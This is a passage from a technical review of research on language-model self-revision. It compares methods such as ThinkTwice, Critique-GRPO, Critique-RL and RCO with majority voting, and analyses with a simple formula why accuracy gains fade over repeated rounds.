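| DAPO | 36.7 | 44.3 | 62.1 | 66.7 |
| ThinkTwice | 39.2 | 49.3 | 64.2 | 69.4 |

On direct answers to AIME, Qwen3-4B scored 44.11% after ThinkTwice and 39.06% after ordinary GRPO, a lead of 5 points. After refinement, the lead grew to 11.5 points, so better refinement added about 6.5. Across all five tests, the lead after refinement was 4.5 points, about three quarters of which was already present in the first answers. OLMo3-7B's first answers on AIME were no better after ThinkTwice than after GRPO, so its whole advantage on that test came from refinement.

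Refinement raised the untrained Qwen3-4B's AIME score by 16.1 points, almost exactly as much as it raised the ThinkTwice model's. After GRPO training, the gain fell to 9.9 points. The ThinkTwice model had fewer problems left to solve, so refinement removed a larger share of its failures, 29% compared with 23% for the untrained model and 16% after GRPO. ThinkTwice therefore improved refinement somewhat and avoided the decline that came with GRPO.

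Some of this refinement may just be completing unfinished answers. Jiao and colleagues limited each answer to 3,000 tokens, and several of their printed first attempts stop before reaching an answer. In one, which asks for the area of an octagon with equal angles, the model sets up the coordinates correctly and considers two ways of computing the area but never gives a result. The refinement uses the same coordinates and gets the right area, 7/2. A single answer with a limit of 6,000 tokens might also have reached the right area, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

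There is better evidence that the model learned to leave right answers alone. On the training problems, the share of right answers that refinement made wrong fell almost to zero in the second half of training, while the GRPO model's rate stayed more than five times higher than the best ThinkTwice model's. Averaged over the five tests, the ThinkTwice model was also the best at refining first answers written by the other models, so its advantage does not depend on having better first answers.

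Jiao and colleagues tested the trained models for only one round, but gave the untrained models a second round, under the name Self-Refine. The untrained Qwen3-4B's five-test average rose by 8.1 points in the first round and another 2.7 in the second. The untrained OLMo3-7B's rose by 4.7 points and then another 3.6.

### Critique-GRPO

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses revision only during training, to produce correct answers that the model can't find by itself. When every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them under ordinary GRPO. Even after reinforcement learning, one of the paper's models failed all four attempts on 29% of its training problems.

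They gave this model different kinds of feedback on those problems. When told that its answer was wrong, the model corrected it on 7% of them, and adding the right final answer did not help. With a step-by-step critique from another model, it corrected its answer on 55%. Such a critique can contain much of the solution, so the model may have been following it rather than solving the problems itself.

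Their method, Critique-GRPO, applies this whenever all the attempts at a problem are wrong:

1. A critic writes a critique of each attempt. In the main experiments, the critic is GPT-4o.
2. The model revises its attempts using the critiques.
3. The researchers add some of the revisions to the training batch, choosing right ones first.
4. The update makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. For the added revisions, it gives extra weight to tokens that the model would have been unlikely to write.

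The update changes the probability of a revision given only the question, not the failed attempt or the critique. The model therefore practises answering, as in Constitutional AI and CGD, so the gains should appear in first answers. Zhang and colleagues tested only first answers, using one round of revision in training and none at test time.

In the self-critique version, the model being trained also writes the critiques. The figures show the percentage of first answers that Qwen3-8B got right. The average covers eight tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

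| Training | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 53.2 |
| CFT | 36.7 | 54.2 |
| GRPO | 50.0 | 63.8 |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO | 53.3 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, GPT-4o's critiques | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, the model's own critiques | 60.0 | 68.1 |

The model's own critiques worked almost as well as GPT-4o's, so a developer without a stronger model could use this method. But the gain is less certain than it looks. Dr. GRPO is a fairer baseline than GRPO because Critique-GRPO already includes Dr. GRPO's corrections, and the self-critique version beats Dr. GRPO by 3.7 points. Without AIME and the 40-question AMC, the lead is 1.7 points. According to the abstract, self-critique also gains 16.7 points over GRPO on AIME 2024, but the results table shows a gain of 10 points, or three questions.

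On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers added the parts of the method one at a time, with GPT-4o as the critic. Adding a revision to the batch raised the average by 0.6 points over Dr. GRPO, and choosing better revisions raised it by another 0.7. Giving extra weight to unlikely tokens added 3.1 points, but more than two thirds of that gain came from seven AMC questions. How the update uses the right answers seems to matter more than having critiques supply them.

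### Rewarding honest self-assessment

Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes mathematical proofs, with a reward that depends partly on how accurately the model assesses its own work. None of the rewards described above does. In RLERR, a judge scored the quality of the model's reflection, but the model didn't have to grade itself.

The researchers first trained a verifier to find flaws in proofs and score them. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with small gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its scores were to theirs. The verifier could still give the right score while reporting flaws that didn't exist, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. With this check in the reward, the average quality of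 the verifier's reports, as scored by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The proof writer then learns to write a proof, an assessment of it and a score. If the verifier gives the proof a score of s, the writer gives it s′, and m is the quality of the written assessment, the reward for a properly formatted response is

0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*

A worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the writer describes its flaws accurately, and 0 if the writer calls it perfect. A proof with small gaps receives 0.62 if the writer assesses it accurately, and at most 0.50 if the writer calls it perfect. Accurate self-assessment always increases the reward, but a correct proof increases it far more, so the best strategy is to find and fix flaws before submitting.

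This procedure ends with one model that writes, criticises and revises, whereas Critique-RL trains a separate critic. The writer starts from the verifier's parameters, and the researchers alternate between training it to write and training it to verify. In later iterations, repeated checks by the models replace the human scores.

Shao and colleagues tested revision on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model wrote a proof and an assessment of it, then used both to write a better proof, repeating this until it gave its proof a perfect score or ran out of attempts. They ran this process 32 times for each problem, allowing between one and eight attempts, and scored the results with the verifier.

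| Score, from 0 to 1 | One attempt | Up to eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average final proof | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Proof the model rated best out of 32 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

These approximate values come from a third-party reading of Shao and colleagues' chart. They show that revision kept helping for up to seven rounds. They also show that the model's ratings are informative, since the proofs it rated best scored far higher than the average. The CFT model, by contrast, seemed to lack an accurate critic.

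The verifier that scored the proofs is the same kind of model as the one that wrote them, so both may miss the same flaws. The gains may also come partly from extra space, as with ThinkTwice, because the model sometimes found flaws in a proof but had no room left to repair them within its 128,000-token limit. There is no comparison version trained without the self-assessment reward, so these results can't show how much that reward contributed.

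In the most ambitious test, the model searched for proofs of competition problems, and human experts graded the results. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 assessments of each proof. In each iteration, it took the 64 best proofs and revised each one eight times, using a different assessment each time. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 assessments, or after 16 iterations. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition, where the best human score was 90. For problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

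Strong models can also reach this level without training for self-assessment. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* used only prompts to make a model check and revise its proofs. The procedure solved five of the six IMO problems with each of the three models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Choosing the best of 32 separate solutions instead scored between 21.4% and 38.1%, depending on the model.

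## Why gains shrink after the first round

Most of the methods described so far used a single round. Where researchers tried more, later rounds usually added less than the first. Part of this decline is arithmetic, and the rest depends on which errors remain and how much the model uses its previous answer.

### Constant rates

A round changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)ρ − *a*δ. Adding the starting accuracy *a* gives the accuracy after the round:

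next accuracy = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)*a*

Suppose *a* = 0.60, ρ = 0.15 and δ = 0.05. After one round, accuracy is 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.630. Putting 0.630 back into the formula gives 0.654, and another round gives 0.673. The gains are 3.0, 2.4 and 1.9 points, each 0.80 times the one before. They shrink even though ρ and δ stay the same, because after each round the model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break.

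Accuracy stops changing when a round breaks as many answers as it fixes, which happens at

*a* = ρ / (ρ + δ)

In the example, the limit is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. A model that starts at 0.80 with the same rates gets worse each round because it starts above the limit.

The limit does not depend on first-pass accuracy. If training improves a model's first answers without changing ρ or δ, repeated revision gradually erases the benefit. At these rates, a ten-point lead in first-pass accuracy shrinks to 8 points after one round and 3.3 after five. In practice, training that improves first answers will probably change ρ and δ too.

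With an answer key, δ is zero and the limit rises to 100%. The model in the example would then reach 82% after five rounds, even though it is no better at fixing errors.

### Hard errors and fresh attempts

ρ is likely to fall after round 1, because the errors that survive tend to be the hard ones. If ρ drops to 0.03 and δ stays at 0.05, accuracy after round 2 is 0.03 + 0.92 × 0.630 = 0.610, which loses two thirds of the first round's gain. After round 3 it is 0.591, lower than the accuracy of the first answers.

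The fix rate can fall even if the model's chance of fixing its answer to each question stays the same. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong, and in each round the model has a 60% chance of fixing each of 10 wrong answers and no chance of fixing the other 30. The overall fix rate starts at 6 in 40, or 0.15 as before, but falls as the model corrects the fixable errors. If the model also has a 60% chance per round of fixing each answer it breaks, accuracy goes from 60% to 63.0%, 64.1% and 64.4%, and levels off at 64.6% instead of 75%. Accuracy can rise and then fall only if some of the broken answers stay broken.

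Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, found that models often repeat the same kind of error after critiquing it. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3, to invent trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Other models judged the questions, and the model that wrote a rejected question then explained what was wrong with it and tried again. The share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed retries had the same kind of fault as the original. If one fault is much more common than the others, some of this repetition is chance.

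Gains can also stop early because the model starts over instead of repairing its answer. A model that ignores its old answer has the same chance *a* of being right whether the old answer was right or wrong. Then ρ = *a* and δ = 1 − *a*, so ρ + δ = 1 and accuracy does not change. If the old answer helps a little, nearly all the benefit comes in the first round.

With the re-answering prompt, QwQ-32B's gain fell from 1.4 points in the first round to 0.3 in the second. If the rates of fixing wrong answers and breaking right ones stayed constant, their sum, ρ + δ, would have to be about 0.8 to produce this drop, which would mean the model was close to answering afresh each round. A falling fix rate could produce the same figures, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which explanation is right.

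### Stopping when the critique approves

The formula doesn't account for the fact that many loops stop revising an answer once the critique approves it. Suppose the model approves 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and half of its revisions of rejected answers are right. The rates in round 1 are the same as before. The model corrects a fraction ρ = 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 of its wrong answers and makes a fraction δ = 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 of its right answers wrong.

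In this example, the model stops revising any answer it approves. If 60 of 100 answers are right at the start, it approves 54 right answers and 28 wrong ones in round 1, then revises the other 18 and gets 9 of them right. Accuracy rises to 63%, the same as it would if approved answers could still be revised later. But round 2 can change only the 18 unapproved answers, so accuracy rises by 0.9 points instead of 2.4. It levels off at 64.1% instead of 75%, mainly because the model can no longer correct the 28 wrong answers it approved in round 1.

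Stopping also limits the damage when revision goes badly. If the fix rate drops to 0.03 after round 1, stopping reduces the loss in round 2 from 2.0 points to 0.2. Scores in such a loop will therefore change little after the first round, whether or not the model is still good at revising.

### How well the formula fits

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They asked each question again for five rounds, showing the model only its latest answer. They measured ρ and δ in a single round and used them to predict the accuracy of the others. In their charts, the predictions closely follow the measured accuracy, though the paper gives no figure for the error. For Llama-3-8B, both rates stayed nearly constant from round to round.

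In another test, the researchers supplied the starting answers and varied the share that were correct from 0% to 100%. Llama-3-8B ended at about the same accuracy each time, as the formula predicts. But this would also happen if each question had its own constant rates, so the result does not show that all errors are equally easy to fix.

The wording of the prompt can change the limit that accuracy approaches over repeated revision. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B "Are you sure?" about its GSM8K answers, that limit fell below the model's first-pass accuracy, and its score dropped with each round. None of the eight models they tested was a long-reasoning model.

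*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that introduced CFT) applied the same formula to long-reasoning models. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on five mathematics tests, the predicted limit differed from the final accuracy by 2.88 points on average, but by 0.1 points or less on three of the tests.

This fit means less if the rates come from the same runs as the final accuracy, as the paper's definition of the limit suggests. Once accuracy levels off, revision fixes as many answers as it breaks, so ρ / (ρ + δ) equals the accuracy by arithmetic. Yang and colleagues ran a harder test by predicting later rounds from the first.

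The formula also suggests revising answers only to questions where the model's chance of a right first answer is below the limit. The MarkovScale method does this using a separate verifier. On GSM8K, it brought the same 7B model to over 93% within eight rounds, while revising every answer gave 88.4%.

### Revision compared with answering again

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their old answers at all. Its main task, MalAlgoQA, gives a mathematics question, an answer that may be wrong, and four explanations, and asks which explanation leads to that answer. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each chose an explanation. The researchers then showed each model its own choice, presented as another annotator's, and asked it to agree or disagree.

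The researchers measured the effect of revision in bits. They ran each model ten times to estimate the probability P that it gives the right answer, and defined the information gain from a revision as

log₂ P(right after) − log₂ P(right before)

If a model is right in five runs out of ten before revising and eight out of ten afterwards, the gain is log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.68 bits. This measure puts different tasks on one scale. As Tao and colleagues point out, it only restates the change in the probability of a right answer, so it adds no evidence beyond accuracy.

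On MalAlgoQA, the gain from one revision was close to zero or slightly negative for all five models. Compared with answering again without seeing their first answers, seeing them changed the models' accuracy by between −2.0 and +0.4 points. Only the largest loss, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was statistically significant. Human annotators who followed the same instructions improved from 83% to 88%, so useful revision was possible on this task.

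Results on the other two tasks were mixed. When the models rated film reviews from 1 to 10, revision increased the error of all five, partly because the prompt invited disagreement. On questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 53.0% to 54.8%, a statistically significant gain, although the paper says no model had a significant gain.

Tao and colleagues then ran up to five passes on MalAlgoQA with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in three ways:

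- the model revised its own latest answer
- the model saw two independent answers of its own and revised them
- the model revised an answer from the other model

In all three cases, revisions after the first added almost nothing. Ordinary self-revision gained nothing even in the first round. A model improved clearly only when it saw an answer from a stronger model, and all of that improvement came in the first round.

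The models had some ability to detect their mistakes on this task. They changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but often replaced them with other wrong answers. Even when the researchers told them that an answer was wrong, Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral-Large found the right one only 17% of the time, while picking at random from the other three options would have succeeded 33% of the time. These two models did worse than chance because they kept preferring wrong answers, not just because the questions were hard. GPT-4o did no better than chance, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did somewhat better, at 37% and 41%.

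Tao and colleagues' general explanation, that revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer without outside information, is too broad because it rules out gains from reasoning alone. A mathematics question already determines its answer, so a model that gets it wrong lacks correct reasoning rather than information. More reasoning can correct the error, as it did when models revised their answers to the SAT logic puzzles.

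The experiment is also narrow because models were asked for only a sentence or two of explanation, which left little room for a real critique. But newer models did no better under these conditions. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% after one revision, and GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%.

### Revising prompts

In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) found a similar pattern in a different task, even with outside feedback. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B as an advisor that writes prompts for another model, gpt-oss-20b. The advisor is given ten of gpt-oss-20b's attempts at a task, each marked right or wrong, and writes a prompt to help gpt-oss-20b do better. Its reward is the accuracy gpt-oss-20b reaches with that prompt, and its training did not include revising prompts.

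The researchers then had four models (the trained advisor, the untrained Qwen model, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5) revise their own prompts once, using fresh marked attempts. Across three tests, accuracy rose by less than 3 points in almost every case. The exception was the untrained model on PlanBench, a test of planning how to stack blocks, where it started with weak prompts and gained about 9 points.

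The results differed when all four models revised the same prompts, written by the untrained model. The figures are the resulting gains in accuracy, in percentage points. Enigmata is a set of puzzles, and BBEH is a harder version of BIG-Bench Hard.

| Reviser | Enigmata | BBEH |
|---|---|---|
| Trained advisor | +9.6 | +4.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +4.2 |

The trained advisor was clearly the best reviser on Enigmata, so its small gains on its own prompts don't mean it can't revise. But it may have been writing new prompts more than repairing the weak ones. Its revisions brought gpt-oss-20b to about 50% on Enigmata and 24% on BBEH, while the prompts it wrote from scratch gave 51.6% and 27.5%. Starting from a weak prompt didn't help it, and may have hurt slightly. Singhal and colleagues tested only one round of revision, so we can't tell from these results how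 quickly gains fade.

### Critics trained for their effect on revisions

Two studies from 2025 report gains that continue over several rounds. Both trained a separate critic and rewarded it for critiques that lead to better revisions.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from two copies of the same Qwen2.5 model. They fine-tuned one copy, the actor, to answer questions and revise its answers, then left it unchanged. They trained the other, the critic, by reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewarded the critic for correctly judging whether an answer was right. The second also rewarded it when the actor's revised answer was right.

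The researchers added the first stage because the obvious rewards had failed. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was right, the critic became too cautious and the actor fixed few errors. A larger reward for fixing errors made the critic too aggressive, and the actor changed more right answers to wrong ones. In each case, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

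They compared Critique-RL with other ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Final accuracy | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | 45.7 | – |
| Reinforcement learning on answers | 49.8 | – |
| Actor with a critic trained by SFT | 51.8 | 67.6 |
| SCoRe, one model | 56.5 | 72.5 |
| Actor with Critique-RL's critic | 58.4 | 85.2 |

One round raised the smaller Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH from 36.9% to 48.6%. Further rounds raised it more, but only a chart shows by how much. In each round, the actor and critic received all the earlier answers and critiques, so they could avoid repeating a failed repair. The many-round formula does not account for this history because it assumes that only the latest answer matters.

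Some of the gain may only restore accuracy that the actor lost during fine-tuning. The 7B actor scored 75.7% on GSM8K, and the critic raised this to 87.7%. The CFT study measured the same Qwen model at 85.4% before any fine-tuning. The two studies may have tested the model differently, but a gap of about ten points suggests that much of the improvement made up for that loss.

In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic with refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO). For each answer, the critic wrote four critiques, and the actor model wrote five revisions from each one. A larger Qwen model acted as judge and compared every revision with the first answer. Each critique's reward was the share of its revisions that the judge preferred to the first answer, with ties counting as half.

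The researchers tested critics on dialogue, summaries, general questions, mathematics and code, using five Llama models as the actors that wrote and revised the answers. GPT-4, the judge, preferred the revision 75.8% of the time when the critic was an untrained Llama-3-8B, and 84.3% of the time after that critic was trained with RCO. On MATH, the actors' average accuracy was 17.1% on first answers, 25.4% after revision with the untrained critic and 32.3% after revision with the trained one. Some of the actors were weaker than the critic, so a critique could supply knowledge that the actor lacked.

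GPT-4 rated answers revised with RCO critics higher after each of three rounds, while answers revised with the alternatives improved little after the second. The ratings measure quality rather than correctness, and the results for individual rounds again come only from a chart. Constitutional AI's scores also rose with every revision, but most of the visible improvement came in the first.

### The critic, the reward or the task

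Having a separate critic seems to explain only a little of the difference. SCoRe used a single model and came within two points of Critique-RL's final accuracy, although SCoRe's verdicts were much less accurate. RCO training also helped when Llama-3-8B critiqued answers from an untrained copy of itself. GPT-4 preferred the revised answers 78.4% of the time, up from 71.0% before the training.

The evidence that the reward matters is stronger. Yu and colleagues trained another version of each critic on the critiques that the Qwen judge most preferred, regardless of how they affected the revisions. For Llama-3-8B, this lowered the share of preferred revisions from 75.8% to 72.9%, while rewarding the effect on revisions raised it to 84.3%. Critiques that a judge prefers evidently do not always help. In Xi and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the supervised critic's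 gain.

Whether revision helps also depends on the starting accuracy. At 45.7%, a round of revision helps if ρ, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is more than about 0.84 times δ, the share of correct answers it makes wrong. Xi and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B critic for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already scored 84.6% on MATH-500. For revision to help there, ρ had to be at least 5.5 times δ, and the gain was only 2.0 points. Zhang notes that this problem is most relevant for reasoning models because they already answer most questions correctly.

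The reward and the room for improvement probably explain more than the separate critic does. To settle the question, researchers would need to train a single model and a two-model setup with the same reward, then report how many answers each round fixes and how many it breaks. Neither study did this.

### The same compute spent on voting

Even a real gain from revision may not justify the extra tokens if a majority vote does better with the same number. Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. Voting beat a debate between copies of GPT-3.5, SCoRe's revisions beat plain voting, and RISE's revisions did so only when the model had learned from a stronger teacher.

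In MarkovScale, Wang and colleagues test long-reasoning models and compare rethinking the latest answer for up to 8 or 64 rounds with voting over 8 or 64 independent answers. The figures are average accuracy (%) on MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC 2023 and two AIME exams.

| Model | First answer | Rethinking, 8 | Vote, 8 | Rethinking, 64 | Vote, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1 | 66.5 | 64.9 | 69.6 | 67.9 |
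| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.8 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.1 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 79.7 | 83.4 |

Rethinking did not help QwQ-32B, the strongest of the three models, while voting added almost four points. For the two smaller models, the methods came out about even. Rethinking's lead over voting on Llama after 8 rounds is doubtful because it depends on GSM8K. Llama's first answers scored only 71.1% there, lower than on the much harder MATH-500, so rethinking may mainly have repaired badly formatted or unfinished answers. After 64 rounds, rethinking leads by 1.4 points on Llama even without GSM8K, but that lead came from two AIME questions and one AMC question. Going from 8 rounds to 64 added about three points for each of the smaller models, but more than four fifths of that gain came from four AIME questions.

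The comparison matches the number of answers, not tokens, and rethinking used somewhat fewer tokens. For the Qwen model, eight rounds took about 21,400 tokens per MATH-500 question, while eight answers as long as its first would take about 23,500. The difference was larger on GSM8K, at 4,800 versus 8,200 tokens. Double-Checker's later rounds also used few tokens, so comparing by number of answers can be unfair to revision.

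Xi and colleagues found that their revision method clearly outperformed a vote over the same number of samples from the model trained by reinforcement learning on answers. They counted an answer, a critique and a revision as three samples. The figures are accuracy on MATH (%).

| Samples | Critique-RL | Vote over answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.4 | 52.4 |
| 6 | 59.1 | 55.0 |
| 12 | 65.9 | 56.8 |

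This is the best evidence that trained critique can be worth the extra compute, although it too counts samples instead of tokens. But it leaves out a strong alternative, using the same critic to choose among independent answers. If the critic is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the filter formula predicts that about 83% of the answers the critic accepts would be right. Uneven difficulty would lower the true figure, perhaps by a lot, but it could still exceed 58.4%.

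Voting also stops improving eventually, because with enough samples it gets a question right only if the right answer is the model's most common one. It also needs answers that can match exactly, which rules out proofs, summaries and prompts. For those tasks, a model can instead write several independent attempts and keep the best. This did about as well as revision on OpenAI's summaries, but far worse on the 2025 IMO problems.
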